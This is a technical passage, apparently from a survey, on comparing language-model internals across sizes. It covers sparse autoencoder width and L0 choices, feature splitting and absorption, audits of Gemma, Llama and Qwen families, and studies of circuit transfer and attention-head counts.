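In a wider dictionary, several specific features can replace one general feature, which researchers call feature splitting. For example, a narrow dictionary might have a single feature that is active on the name of any day of the week, and that feature can only reconstruct an average of the seven days. A wider dictionary can have a separate feature for each day. It still needs only one active feature per token and reconstructs each day more accurately, so training favours the split. If the narrow dictionary belongs to a large model and the wide one to a small model, a researcher could wrongly conclude that only the large model has a general concept of days of the week.

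To help others study splitting, Lieberum and colleagues trained dictionaries of six widths, from 16K to 524K features, on the middle layers of Gemma 2 2B and 9B. In the 9B model, the typical feature was active on fewer tokens in the wider dictionaries. Splitting would have this effect, but so would adding new features for rare concepts.

Feature absorption stops a general feature from activating on some inputs where it applies. *Sparse but Wrong* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2025) gives the example of the token "Canada", for which a model's activation might be the sum of directions for "country", "North America", "starts with C" and "noun". Suppose that a dictionary has one feature for "starts with C" and another for "Canada". In the loss that Lieberum and colleagues used, every active feature adds a penalty of λ, so using both adds 2λ. If the "Canada" feature's direction also includes "starts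 with C", that feature alone can reconstruct both parts and adds only λ. The "starts with C" feature then stays inactive on "Canada" but still activates on other words that start with C. It looks unreliable, although the model represents the first letter of every word.

Splitting and absorption both require specific features such as "Friday" or "Canada", so wider dictionaries are more prone to them. A low L0 makes absorption worse because it leaves less room for a general and a specific feature to be active together. In narrow dictionaries, features that often occur together distort one another, a problem that *When Are Two SAE Latents the Same Feature?* (2026) lists alongside splitting and absorption.

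McDougall and colleagues used Matryoshka training for Gemma Scope 2, which is meant to reduce absorption. This method requires the first part of a dictionary to reconstruct the activations without the rest, so the features in that part have to stay general. Matryoshka training may also make dictionaries less repeatable. *Beyond SAEs* (2026) reports that Matryoshka dictionaries trained on Pythia 160M with different seeds had an agreement score of 0.67, compared with 0.78 for top-k dictionaries. Both types had a 4-fold expansion and an L0 of 32.

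Peng, Kleinberg and Garg (2026), in *A Testable Theory of Atomic Features*, dispute the idea that wider dictionaries just have more specific features. Assuming that every activation is a sum of a few features from one fixed set, they prove that wider dictionaries with a suitable L0 recover more of this set, starting with the most common features. To test this, they trained dictionaries with 512 to 131,072 features on two text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. About 70% of the features in the 4K-feature dictionaries had a match in every wider one. Some general features disappeared at intermediate widths and returned in the widest dictionaries.

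If language models behave the same way, a general feature that has split may reappear in a wider dictionary, so it is worth searching several widths. But about 30% of the features in the 4K dictionaries lacked a match in at least one wider dictionary, and an earlier study of language models found no standard set of features across widths.

### Equal width or equal expansion

The simplest rule is to give every model a dictionary with the same number of features, as Gemma Scope 2 does. The table shows the resulting expansion factors. *Gemma explained* (Ji, 2025) gives the activation widths for the 1B and 27B models, and the Gemma documentation's *gm.nn.Gemma3_4B* page gives the width for the 4B.

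| Gemma 3 model | Activation width | 16K features | 65K | 262K | 1M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 640 | 26× | 102× | 410× | 1,638× |
| 1B | 1,152 | 14× | 57× | 228× | 910× |
| 4B | 2,560 | 6.4× | 26× | 102× | 410× |
| 12B | 3,840 | 4.3× | 17× | 68× | 273× |
| 27B | 5,376 | 3.0× | 12× | 49× | 195× |

A 16K dictionary is large for the 270M model and small for the 27B. If the larger model represents more concepts, its dictionary has to omit or merge more of them, while the smaller model's dictionary has room to split concepts into finer features. Using the same width for both therefore tends to hide the larger model's additional concepts.

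The stated width can also overstate how many features are usable. Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) found in *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders* that up to 90% of a dictionary's features could stop activating during training. Countermeasures reduced this to 7% in a dictionary of 16 million features. Matching the number of live features is better than matching the stated width.

Alibaba instead used the same 16-fold expansion for all the dense models in *Qwen-Scope*, so Qwen3 1.7B has 32K features per layer and Qwen3.5 27B has 80K. This gives the larger model more room, but it also changes how often features are active:

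average share of tokens on which a feature is active = L0 ÷ width

With k = 50, the average feature is active on one token in 655 in the 1.7B model and one in 1,638 in the 27B. Features in the larger model are 2.5 times rarer because its dictionary is 2.5 times wider. If a team reported more specialised features in the larger model, this difference in width might be the only cause.

Equal expansion also assumes that the number of concepts grows in proportion to activation width, but there is no strong reason to expect that. Gemma 3 27B has about 100 times as many parameters as the 270M model, but its activation vectors are only 8.4 times as long.

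The choice of rule also determines which comparisons the first Gemma Scope allows. At equal width, researchers can compare all three Gemma 2 sizes only through the mid-depth 131K dictionaries, whose expansion factors are 57 for the 2B, 37 for the 9B and 28 for the 27B. Matching expansion factors instead gives them more options for comparing the 2B and 27B. The 27B's activation vectors have twice as many dimensions as the 2B's, so a 65K dictionary on the 2B has the same expansion factor as a 131K dictionary on the 27B. The 2B has 65K dictionaries in every layer, so researchers can compare its layers 5, 12 and 19 with layers 10, 22 and 34 of the 27B, which are at nearly the same relative depths. Lieberum and colleagues trained both sets on 8 billion tokens.

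### Equal L0 or equal reconstruction quality

Matching L0 across models means describing each token with the same number of features. But a larger model may represent more things at once, in which case the same L0 leaves more of them out. The same L0 is also a larger fraction of the activation width in a smaller model. The highest L0 target in Gemma Scope 2 is 150, which is 23% of the activation width in the 270M model and 3% in the 27B. Reconstruction becomes trivial as L0 approaches the activation width. In GPT-2 small, whose activation width is 768, Gao and colleagues found that features became less useful at an L0 of 512.

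In Gemma Scope 2, the "medium" label covers L0 values from 30 to 60, so two "medium" dictionaries can differ in L0 by a factor of two.

Another rule is to adjust the settings until both dictionaries reconstruct their models equally well. A common measure puts the reconstruction back into the model and checks how well it still predicts text:

loss recovered = (loss with the activation removed − loss with the reconstruction) ÷ (loss with the activation removed − normal loss)

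Removing the activation does so much damage that nearly any dictionary scores well. Neuronpedia's *gemma-2-2b · 12-gemmascope-res-16k* page lists results from SAEBench, a public set of tests for SAEs, for a 16K dictionary on layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B. The model's loss is normally 2.94, rises to 3.05 with the reconstruction, and reaches 12.44 with the activation removed. The score is the fraction of the increase from removal that the reconstruction avoids, which is 9.39 ÷ 9.50, or 0.99. A dictionary that did twice as much damage would still score 0.98. Dictionaries for two models could therefore score almost the same even if one was much worse.

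Gao and colleagues prefer to measure a reconstruction by how much training compute a model would need to reach the same loss as the original model with the reconstruction in place. Their dictionary of 16 million features recovered 98.2% of GPT-4's loss by the usual measure, but the resulting loss matched that of a model trained with only 10% of GPT-4's training compute.

A graded suite allows a rough version of the same measure. If a dictionary raised Pythia 2.8B's loss to that of Pythia 1.0B, it would have kept the equivalent of about a third of the larger model's training compute, since both models were trained on the same number of tokens.

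Good reconstruction doesn't guarantee meaningful features. Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide dictionary could reconstruct every activation perfectly with one active feature per token, by having a separate feature for each possible activation. Matching reconstruction quality across models can also require very different widths or L0 values, which brings back the problems of feature splitting and absorption.

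### The width a larger model needs

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI measured how a dictionary's error depends on its width n and number of active features k. For GPT-4, they fitted

error = exp(−0.50 + 0.26 ln k − 0.017 ln n − 0.042 ln k · ln n) + exp(−1.32 − 0.085 ln k)

An error of 0 means perfect reconstruction, and 1 is no better than always predicting the average activation. The second part doesn't contain n, so a wider dictionary can't reduce it. At k = 32 it is about 0.20. The formula gives these errors:

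| Features | k = 32 | k = 128 |
|---|---|---|
| 16,384 | 0.51 | 0.43 |
| 131,072 | 0.42 | 0.34 |
| 1,048,576 | 0.36 | 0.28 |
| 16,777,216 | 0.30 | 0.23 |

Increasing k from 32 to 128 in a dictionary of 131,072 features lowers the reconstruction error from 0.42 to 0.34. Reaching 0.34 with k = 32 would take about 2.4 million features. A fourfold mismatch in L0 can therefore affect reconstruction as much as a nearly 19-fold mismatch in width.

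The formula describes dictionaries for GPT-4 only and has no term for the size of the language model. In a separate experiment, the team trained dictionaries with k = 32 on models of different sizes that shared GPT-4's architecture and training setup, using activations from five sixths of the way through each model. Larger models needed wider dictionaries to reach the same error, and error fell more slowly as the dictionaries widened.

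Because of this second finding, no fixed ratio of widths can keep the error equal across models. If the reducible part of the error is proportional to n^−0.20 in a small model and n^−0.16 in a large one, halving it takes 32 times as many features in the small model and 76 times as many in the large one. A ratio that matched their errors at one level would therefore not match them at a lower one. Gao and colleagues show that a larger model needs a wider dictionary, but they give no formula for how much wider.

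Wider dictionaries also need more training. For GPT-4, the number of tokens needed for a dictionary with n features to stop improving grew roughly as n^0.65, so a dictionary with 64 times as many features would need about 15 times as many tokens. Lieberum and colleagues trained their 1M dictionaries on only four times as many tokens as their 16K ones. They may have trained the 16K dictionaries for longer than necessary, but the 1M dictionaries could be missing some features because their training was too short.

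*Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2024) later found a similar relationship between width and error for embeddings of scientific abstracts, rather than language models' internal activations. The error fell as n^−0.12 to n^−0.18, and fell faster at higher k. For the part of the error that width can reduce, OpenAI's formula gives n^−0.16 at k = 32 and n^−0.22 at k = 128.

### When L0 is too low

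More recently, Chanin and Garriga-Alonso questioned whether low error is the right goal. They made artificial activations from 50 known features, with 11 active on average, and trained dictionaries on them at three L0 values. With an L0 of 11, the dictionary recovered the features exactly. With 18, it mixed some features but still got many right. With 5, it mixed every feature with others that tended to occur with it.

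Training favored the contaminated features because they gave a lower reconstruction error. At an L0 of 5, their error was 2.73, compared with 4.88 for a dictionary containing the correct features. In a smaller experiment with L0 set to 1.8 instead of the true value of 2, training moved away from the correct features even when it started from them. Matching two dictionaries on reconstruction quality can therefore favor the one with worse features.

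Contamination can also come from concepts that don't often occur together. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso suggest that a feature for French poetry might contain a negative amount of "Harry Potter", because texts about one rarely mention the other. This would make features harder to label and to match between models.

They propose choosing L0 by the average similarity between features:

average similarity = mean of |cosine between two decoder directions| over all pairs of features

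Correct features should overlap less than contaminated ones, and in the artificial data the average overlap between features was lowest at the true L0. In Gemma 2 2B, the L0 with the lowest average overlap also gave the best results on sparse probing, which tests how well a few dictionary features can identify a known concept. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso conclude that most commonly used SAEs have an L0 that is too low.

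This could create a false effect of model size. If a 27B model has more features active per token than a 1B model, an L0 of 50 may be about right for the 1B and far too low for the 27B. The dictionary would then make the larger model's features look more muddled. Researchers could choose a separate L0 for each model by finding the one with the lowest average similarity. Gemma Scope 2 allows only a coarse version of this, because its L0 targets are 10, 50 and 150 in the four layers with the most dictionaries.

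### Testing whether a feature is really missing

Every matching rule distorts something, so a finding is more convincing if it holds under several of them. Karne repeated the main comparison of languages and scripts on Gemma 3 27B with 262K features instead of 16K, and separately with a higher L0, and got nearly the same results. In the 27B model, the expansion factor is 3 with 16K features and 49 with 262K. That range includes the expansion factors of the 16K dictionaries on the 1B and 12B models, which are 14 and 4.3. The unequal expansion factors are therefore unlikely to explain why the pattern held at all three sizes.

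*Sparse Autoencoders Are a Shared Coordinate System for Symbolic Matching* (2026) reports results for 39 combinations of layer, width, L0, model family and model size. The task was matching mathematical statements written in one formal language with their counterparts in another. Features weighted by rarity beat raw activations in every combination, by 0.08 to 0.58 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the direction of the effect is much more certain than its size. Without the weighting, features active on more than 1% of tokens accounted for 56 to 91% of the measured similarity. Two models could also appear to share many features because they share a few very common ones.

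Gemma 3 270M and 4B are a convenient pair for a fair comparison. The 4B model's activation vectors are exactly four times as long, and the widths in Gemma Scope 2 also increase in steps of four. To test whether a feature found in the 4B model is really missing from the 270M, a team could do the following:

1. Compare layers at the same relative depth, such as layer 9 of the 270M and layer 17 of the 4B, which are both about halfway through.
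2. Search the 16K, 65K, 262K and 1M dictionaries of both models. This gives four comparisons at equal width and three at equal expansion (16K with 65K, 65K with 262K, and 262K with 1M). Repeat the search at all three L0 targets, and report the actual L0 and the number of live features.
3. Use the same test sentences throughout. If no single feature fits, check whether several narrow features cover the concept together. If a general feature has gaps, check whether a specific feature is active in its place.
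4. Repeat the search in dictionaries trained with other seeds. A feature that appears in 60% of a model's dictionaries will be missing from any one of them 40% of the time, but from three independent ones only about 6% of the time. Beyond the one combination of width and L0 with released seeds, the team would have to train its own.
5. Look for the concept without a dictionary. Train a linear classifier on each model's raw activations and test it on new sentences. If it finds the concept in the 270M model, the dictionary missed it. The 4B model gives the classifier four times as many numbers to work with, so the team should also train classifiers on randomly assigned labels to see how much that helps. Then remove the direction the classifier found and measure the change in the model's predictions, because a model can contain information that it doesn't use.

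## Commercial model families used as size ladders

Researchers often use Google's Gemma, Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen families as size ladders. The developers built these families as product lines rather than controlled experiments, and tried to make each size as useful as possible for its cost.

Researchers use commercial families partly because their models are much stronger than those in the academic suites. Pythia's largest model scores around chance on MMLU, while Gemma 2 2B scores 52% and Gemma 2 27B scores 75%, according to Google's technical report, *Gemma 2* (2024). Commercial families can also span a wider range of sizes. The Llama 3 generation runs from a 1.2B model to the 405B model described in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), a factor of about 330, compared with about 170 for Pythia. Interpretability tools are also available for these models. TransformerLens, a popular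 library for reading and changing activations, supports Gemma, Llama and Qwen, and Gemma Scope 2 and Qwen-Scope provide dictionaries.

Researchers sometimes assume that only size varies within such a family. In *Multilingual GSM-Symbolic*, Enevoldsen, Herchert and colleagues (2026) tested models, including Gemma 3 and three generations of Qwen, on mathematical word problems in 15 languages. They arranged the models by family and size to estimate the effect of scale with architecture, tokenizer and pretraining mixture held fixed. But Gemma 3 1B is text-only and was trained on 2 trillion tokens, while Gemma 3 27B also processes images and was trained on 14 trillion. Their statistical model has a term for family, which accounts for what all sizes in a family share but not for differences between sizes. Some of the large size effect they report may therefore come from longer training.

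### An audit of the families

| Family and sizes | How the developer made them | Training tokens | Attention | Tied embeddings | Input | Context length |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, 70B, 405B | No pruning or distillation reported | Over 15T | Grouped-query | Not listed on the model card | Text | 128K |
| Llama 3.2 1B, 3B | Pruned from Llama 3.1 8B, then distilled from 8B and 70B | Up to 9T | Grouped-query | Yes | Text | 128K |
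| Gemma 2 2B, 9B | Distilled | 2T, 8T | Grouped-query, heads 256 wide | Yes | Text | 8K |
| Gemma 2 27B | From scratch | 13T | Grouped-query, heads 128 wide | Yes | Text | 8K |
| Gemma 3 1B | Distilled | 2T | Grouped-query | Yes, judging by parameter counts | Text | 32K |
| Gemma 3 4B, 12B, 27B | Distilled | 4T, 12T, 14T | Grouped-query | Yes, judging by parameter counts | Text and images | 128K |
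| Qwen2.5 0.5B, 1.5B, 3B | No pruning or distillation reported | About 18T | Grouped-query | Yes | Text | 32K |
| Qwen2.5 7B, 14B, 32B, 72B | No pruning or distillation reported | About 18T | Grouped-query | No | Text | Up to 128K |
| Qwen3, dense sizes | Smaller chat models distilled from larger ones | About 36T | Grouped-query | Only in the smaller sizes | Text | Up to 128K at 32B |
| Qwen3.5 | Unclear | Unclear | Mixed with recurrent layers | Unclear | Text and images | Unclear |

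In a model with tied embeddings, a single matrix converts tokens into vectors and vectors back into token scores. An untied model has two.

Meta's *Llama 3.2* (2024) confirms that the 1B and 3B models were made from Llama 3.1 8B by structured pruning, which removes whole parts of a trained network and adjusts the remaining weights. Meta then trained them to match the outputs of Llama 3.1 8B and 70B. The model card, Meta's *LLaMA 3.2 1B*, lists up to 9 trillion tokens for this training, while Microsoft's *Meta Llama 3.1 70B* page lists more than 15 trillion for Llama 3.1.

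The 11B and 90B models in the same release are Llama 3.1 text models with image components attached. Meta left the language weights unchanged while training these components, so the models do not add new sizes for text. An experiment that uses the 11B as a size between the 8B and the 70B is mostly measuring the 8B again.

Gemma's training recipe also varies between sizes. Google distilled the two smaller Gemma 2 models but trained the 27B without distillation. Gemma 3 is more consistent because Google distilled every model in the *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025), but the 1B has different inputs and a different context length from the rest. The report predates the 270M model, so researchers need to check that model's recipe separately.

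Qwen2.5 looks the most uniform. Its seven dense sizes share a vocabulary, according to the *Qwen2.5 Technical Report* (2024). A secondary source, *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023, since updated), reports 18 trillion training tokens for Qwen2.5 and 36 trillion for Qwen3. The main difference between sizes is in the embeddings. The *Qwen2.5-Coder Technical Report* (2024), which describes models with the same architecture, shows that Alibaba tied the embeddings in models up to 3B and untied them from 7B.

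Qwen3.5 is the hardest of these families to audit. It mixes attention layers with Gated DeltaNet layers, a recurrent type that Olmicro also uses, so comparing it with Qwen3 means comparing two architectures as well as two generations.

Older families can be irregular too. In OPT, which Meta released in 2022, the 350M model rescales the residual stream after each component adds to it, whereas the other sizes rescale each component's input. The 350M model's token vectors are also half as wide as its residual stream, so it uses an extra matrix to convert between them. If an internal property of OPT jumps at 350M and then returns to the trend, these design differences are the likely cause.

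### What pruning and distillation can hide

A pruned model starts with its parent's weights, so a similarity between the two may be inherited. Suppose a 1B model trained from scratch would never develop copy-suppression heads, but an 8B model has several. If some of those heads survive in a 1B model pruned from the 8B, a researcher may wrongly conclude that size doesn't matter. Pruning can also create a false size effect. If Meta's procedure happened to remove the main head of some circuit, and later training repaired the damage with other components, the pruned model would have a circuit that a 1B model trained from scratch would lack.

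In distillation, the model learns from the teacher's probabilities instead of from the actual next token:

loss = − sum over possible next tokens of (teacher's probability × log of student's probability)

Google measured how much distillation helps by training three small models with and without a 7B teacher. The table gives their perplexity, a measure of prediction error.

| Model | From scratch | Distilled |
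|---|---|---|
| 200M | 23 | 21 |
| 400M | 19 | 17 |
| 1B | 17 | 15 |

The distilled 400M model predicts text as well as the 1B model trained from scratch, so distillation improved prediction as much as a 2.5-fold increase in size. If every model in a family except the largest is distilled, differences between sizes will look smaller than they would without distillation. Gemma 2 has this problem between 9B and 27B. Google's account of its experiments also implies that the 27B was the 9B's teacher, in which case the 9B was trained to match the 27B's predictions. Models with matching predictions can still have different circuits, but the match makes similar circuits more likely.

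Lan and colleagues compared features in Gemma 2 2B and 9B, which are both distilled models. If both had the same teacher, some of the similarity the study found could come from that teacher.

The effect of distillation may also vary between abilities. *Knowledge Distillation During Mid-Training Favors Reasoning over Factual Recall* (2026) reports that it benefits reasoning more than factual recall. If a small distilled model has a weak mechanism for recalling facts, the cause could therefore be distillation as much as size.

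Developers have a strong incentive to keep making smaller models from larger ones. NVIDIA advises developers who want a model family to train the largest model first, then prune and distill it to make the smaller ones. It used Llama 3.1 8B to make a 4B model called Llama-Minitron, which Meta has promoted. Including that model in a Llama size ladder would add another model derived from the 8B.

### Other changes that can pass for size effects

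In both Gemma families, larger models were trained on more tokens. Gemma 3 27B was trained on seven times as many tokens as the 1B, but only about 520 per parameter, compared with 2,000 for the 1B. Comparing the two is therefore difficult because they saw each fact a different number of times, as in Olmicro, and the larger model got less training for its size, as in Pythia.

Tying the input and output embeddings matters most to researchers who read predictions directly from the residual stream. In a tied model, the vector that represents "Mary" as an input is also the direction that raises the score of "Mary" as an output. The residual stream therefore starts out favouring the current token, and later components have to counteract this. An untied model may not have this bias. In Qwen2.5, a change in how early layers affect the output between 3B and 7B could come from the switch to untied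 embeddings. The supported context length also increases between these two sizes, so comparing them is a poor way to test for an effect of size.

Gemma 3 1B, unlike the larger Gemma 3 models, was not trained on images, so a feature for visual layout that first appears at 4B almost certainly reflects the training data rather than model size. The three larger models also had their position encoding rescaled for longer texts near the end of pretraining, which could change heads that attend over long distances. Comparing only the 4B, 12B and 27B models therefore isolates the effect of size much better than a comparison that includes the 1B.

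Head width varies across the Gemma 2 models, as it does in Pythia. Heads in the 27B model are half as wide as those in the 9B model, so a circuit in the 27B model may need more heads to perform the same computation.

### Grouped-query attention

Pythia uses ordinary multi-head attention. Each head computes its own queries, keys and values. The query at the current position is compared with the keys at earlier positions to determine where the head attends, and the values are what it brings back. In grouped-query attention, several heads keep separate queries but share one set of keys and values:

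output of head *i* = softmax(*Q*ᵢ · *K*₉ ÷ √head width) · *V*₉

Here the subscript 9 stands for the group that contains head *i*, and softmax turns the matching scores into attention weights that add up to 1. The group size is the number of query heads divided by the number of key-value heads. Developers use this design because a model has to store the keys and values of all earlier tokens, and sharing them reduces the memory needed.

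| Model | Query heads per layer | Key-value heads per layer | Group size |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1.4B | 16 | 16 | 1 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 16 | 8 | 2 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 14 | 2 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 12 | 2 | 6 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 28 | 4 | 7 |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 40 | 8 | 5 |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 64 | 8 | 8 |

Sharing value vectors between heads makes "one head" ambiguous. Heads in a group can attend to different positions because their queries differ, and replacing the final output of one head affects that head alone. But setting a shared value vector to zero disables every head in the group, which in Qwen2.5 1.5B is half the heads in the layer. A fair comparison with Pythia has to either change one query head at a time in both models or remove Pythia's heads in sets the size of Qwen's groups.

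### Mapping circuits from small Llama models to larger ones

Shao, Cohen and colleagues (2026), in *Differentiable Faithfulness Alignment for Cross-Model Circuit Transfer*, tried to predict a large model's circuit from a small one's. Their method works as follows:

1. Score every attention head and MLP in the small model by its importance to a task. Call the list of scores *s*.
2. Multiply it by a learned matrix *W* to get a score for every component of the large model, and squeeze each score into a number *m* between 0 and 1.
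3. Run the large model on a corrupted prompt, but set each component's activation to *m* × its clean value + (1 − *m*) × its corrupted value.
4. Adjust *W* to reduce the loss below, over many prompts and usually several tasks.

loss = divergence from the large model's normal predictions + λ × average *m*

The first part rewards restoring the model's behaviour, and the second discourages keeping every component. For Llama 1B and 3B, *W* has about 370,000 entries (528 components by 700). Once trained, *W* can be applied to a new task without searching for a circuit in the large model, but training it requires many runs of that model.

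Shao and colleagues kept different fractions of the top-scoring components, measured faithfulness at each fraction and took the area under the resulting curve. An untrained *W* scores about 0.25. The reference is a circuit found directly in the large model with the same type of importance score. In the table, "new task" means *W* was trained only on other tasks, and the figures are averages over six tasks, or five for Qwen2.5. The last two columns cover only the indirect-object task, with *W* trained on that task.

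| Small and large model | Direct, average | Mapped to a new task, average | Direct, indirect object | Mapped, indirect object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 1B to 3B | 0.38 | 0.44 | 0.28 | 0.35 |
| Llama 3 1B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.63 | 0.34 |
| Llama 3 3B to 8B | 0.73 | 0.38 | 0.63 | 0.49 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B | 0.82 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.30 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.29 | 0.91 | 0.24 |
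| Qwen2.5 1.5B to 3B | 0.87 | 0.31 | 0.91 | 0.29 |
| GPT-2 small to medium | 0.45 | 0.21 | 1.42 | 0.22 |
| GPT-2 small to large | 0.47 | 0.36 | 1.30 | 0.30 |
| GPT-2 medium to large | 0.47 | 0.32 | 1.30 | 0.27 |

Shao and colleagues present Llama 1B to 3B as their best pair. On one multiple-choice task, the circuit mapped to the 3B scored 103% as high as the direct circuit, mainly because the direct circuit did poorly. The mapped circuits scored 0.48 in the 3B and 0.51 in the 8B, while the direct circuits scored 0.47 and 1.02. The mapped circuits did about equally well in both models, so these results aren't evidence that transfer weakens as the size gap grows.

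The percentages also overstate how well the weak pairs did, because they don't subtract the untrained score. On the same task, Qwen2.5 0.5B to 1.5B reached 28% of the direct score, but an untrained matrix would have reached 23%.

The Llama pairs still did better than the Qwen pairs, and the audit suggests a possible reason. Meta made the only 1B and 3B Llama 3 models by pruning Llama 3.1 8B, which may also be the 8B model used in the experiment. A learned mapping might work partly by matching components that descend from the same original. By contrast, OpenAI trained the GPT-2 models separately, and on the indirect-object task their mapped circuits stayed close to the untrained score, even though direct search found very good circuits in them.

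This evidence is suggestive but not conclusive, because Llama differs from Qwen and GPT-2 in many other ways. The 3B and 8B pair also had the lowest average of the Llama pairs, so a parent-child relationship doesn't guarantee good transfer. Repeating the experiment on Pythia 1.4B and 2.8B, which share training data but not starting weights, would help separate the effect of shared ancestry from that of a common way of solving the task.

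There is good evidence that the mapping uses information about particular components. Matching layers by relative depth, without training, scored no better than 0.25 on any task. Shuffling the small model's importance scores usually lowered the result to near that level. The exception was ARC-Easy, a set of school science questions, where shuffled scores still gave 0.40, compared with 0.47 for unshuffled scores on a new task. There, *W* had probably learned which parts of the large model are useful in general.

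### An abrupt change in Qwen2.5

Venkatesh (2026), in *Architecture, Not Scale*, argues that the type of attention affects how spread out circuits are more than model size does, though circuits are usually expected to spread out as models grow. The study compares three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models and counts how many attention heads must be removed, in order of importance, to destroy 80% of performance.

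| Model | Indirect object | Induction | Facts that all sizes in the family know |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 160M | 5 | Over 20 | 135 |
| Pythia 1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia 6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

The removal counts for Qwen2.5 and Pythia use different units. Venkatesh notes that removing one head in Qwen2.5 removes the whole group that shares its keys and values. The rankings are consistent with this, because at each size the five most important heads for the indirect-object task all belong to one group. One removal in Qwen2.5 therefore disables six or seven heads, while Pythia needed only two to five removals on that task, so the Qwen circuits are not smaller when counted in heads.

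For induction, six removals could disable up to 36 heads in the 1.5B model and 42 in the 7B, so the advantage over Pythia is uncertain too. Only the result for shared facts clearly holds after the correction, with 50 or more heads in Pythia against about seven in Qwen2.5. Even that comparison used different sets of facts and different prompts for the two families, with questions and answers for Qwen2.5 and sentences to complete for Pythia.

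Pythia 160M did much worse than random guessing on the induction test, and Venkatesh concludes that the model has no measurable induction circuit. Bayat Makou and colleagues found one in the same model, so the test probably missed it.

Venkatesh acknowledges that the families also differ in training data, tokenizer and recipe, and that settling the question would require matched models with and without grouped-query attention. Google trained such a pair at 9B parameters while developing Gemma 2. Their average benchmark scores were nearly equal, 50.8 with grouped-query attention and 50.3 without. This would make them well suited to comparing circuits, but the Gemma 2 release includes only grouped-query models.

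The comparison within Qwen2.5 avoids most of these differences. When Venkatesh removed all attention heads in the first layer, accuracy on facts fell by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B and 93% in the 7B. In the 0.5B, the most important head was in layer 4 (counting from 0). Venkatesh calls the change between 0.5B and 1.5B a discrete phase transition. The paper gives inconsistent counts of the removals needed to break the smallest model's circuit (eight in the text, one in the results table), but the difference in the first layer's importance doesn't depend on that count.

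The audit rules out tied embeddings as the explanation, because the 0.5B and 1.5B models both have them, and the 7B model, which doesn't, behaves like the 1.5B. The difference could still be due to size, depth (24 layers against 28) or chance. Three models are too few to show that a transition is abrupt, especially with a threefold gap in size between the first two. Alibaba also released only one run per size, so the effect of the random seed can't be measured. In Pythia 14M, changing the seed moved an important head from one layer to another.

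The first layer may also do something that almost every task needs. It was the bottleneck for both facts and names in the two larger models, and removing heads from later layers did little harm. Removing the first layer's heads and measuring the loss on ordinary text would test this. If the loss rises enormously, the layer is essential to the model in general, and the experiment has not isolated a circuit for recalling facts.

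### When agreement between families is evidence

A result is more convincing if several families show it, even if each family is flawed, as long as the flaws are unrelated. Suppose the flaws in any one family have a 20% chance of producing a certain false trend. Three families with independent flaws would all show it only 0.8% of the time, but the chance is still 20% if one common flaw is responsible.

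Comparing several families can rule out explanations that a single family leaves open. Suppose a type of attention head becomes more common with size in Pythia, Gemma 3 and Qwen2.5. The Pythia models were all trained on the same number of tokens and without a teacher, so neither longer training nor distillation explains the trend there. Unlike Qwen2.5, Gemma 3 doesn't switch to untied embeddings at larger sizes, so that switch can't explain the trend in all three.

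The same argument is much weaker when evidence from Llama 3.2 and Gemma is used to claim that mechanisms stay the same across sizes. Both developers trained small models to imitate larger ones, which favours similarity across sizes in both families. Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 come from one developer, so they shouldn't count as two independent families. Families can also agree because they were tested with the same flawed method. Testing Llama and Gemma by zeroing shared values would repeat the problem in Venkatesh's head counts, and agreement from more families wouldn't fix it.

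*Mechanistic Analysis Of Universality* (Bhardia, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) directly compared model families, using six models that all answered questions such as "Is 1923 > 1987?" with at least 98% accuracy. In four Qwen models, from 1.7B to 7B, one or two attention heads about 61 to 67% of the way through the layers appeared to produce the answer. Plots of the main directions of variation in the residual stream separated the "yes" and "no" questions after that layer but not before it. In Llama 3 8B and Gemma 2 9B, the questions were already separated before the layer with the strongest head.

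Bhardia and colleagues conclude that the Qwen circuit doesn't carry over to the other families. But the Llama and Gemma models were also the two largest and the only ones labelled as instruction-tuned, so size or tuning may explain the difference instead of family. The evidence that processing is spread across heads is also stronger in Gemma than in Llama. In Llama, restoring the strongest head recovered 23% of the normal difference, and restoring the next recovered 9%. The gap was smaller in Qwen2.5 7B, where the figures were 22% and 13%. In Gemma, the top three heads each recovered 7 to 8%.

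Gemma 2 9B therefore shows that grouped-query attention alone is not enough to concentrate a circuit in a few heads. Its groups have only two heads each, though, so Venkatesh's explanation could still hold for models with larger groups.

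## Size-graded families inside AI companies

AI companies also train series of models in graded sizes that they never release, mainly to plan their larger models. Loss changes so regularly with size that a developer can fit a trend to small models and estimate a larger model's loss before training it. Company researchers can then study the internals of the same models, as Olsson, Elhage and colleagues did at Anthropic for *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022).

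Anthropic's suite had six models ranging from 13M to 13B parameters, not counting embeddings. This is a 1,000-fold range, compared with about 600-fold for Pythia, which came out a year later. In each model, the width of the residual stream is 128 times the number of layers, so depth and width always increase together. Pythia's 1.0B model, by contrast, has fewer layers than its 410M model. All six Anthropic models were trained on the same text in the same order. The main irregularity is that the 13B model's attention heads are twice as wide as those in the other models.

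Model families built inside AI companies can include larger models than academic suites do. Google DeepMind has published work on a family whose largest model has 70B parameters, and Anthropic on one whose largest has 52B, while the largest Pythia model has 12B. These companies also build widely used assistants, so their model families are probably closer to deployed systems than academic suites are.

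Outsiders have no weights, training text or checkpoints for these model families. They can't try a different threshold for what counts as an induction head, look for a mechanism the company didn't consider, or find out which experiments it left out. They can still repeat the experiment on open models, and two outside researchers reported doing so in comments published with the Anthropic paper. Adam Scherlis of Redwood Research reported that induction heads reliably appeared in two-layer models. Tom Lieberum, then a master's student, found likely induction heads in GPT-2 and GPT-Neo.

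### Six arguments about induction heads

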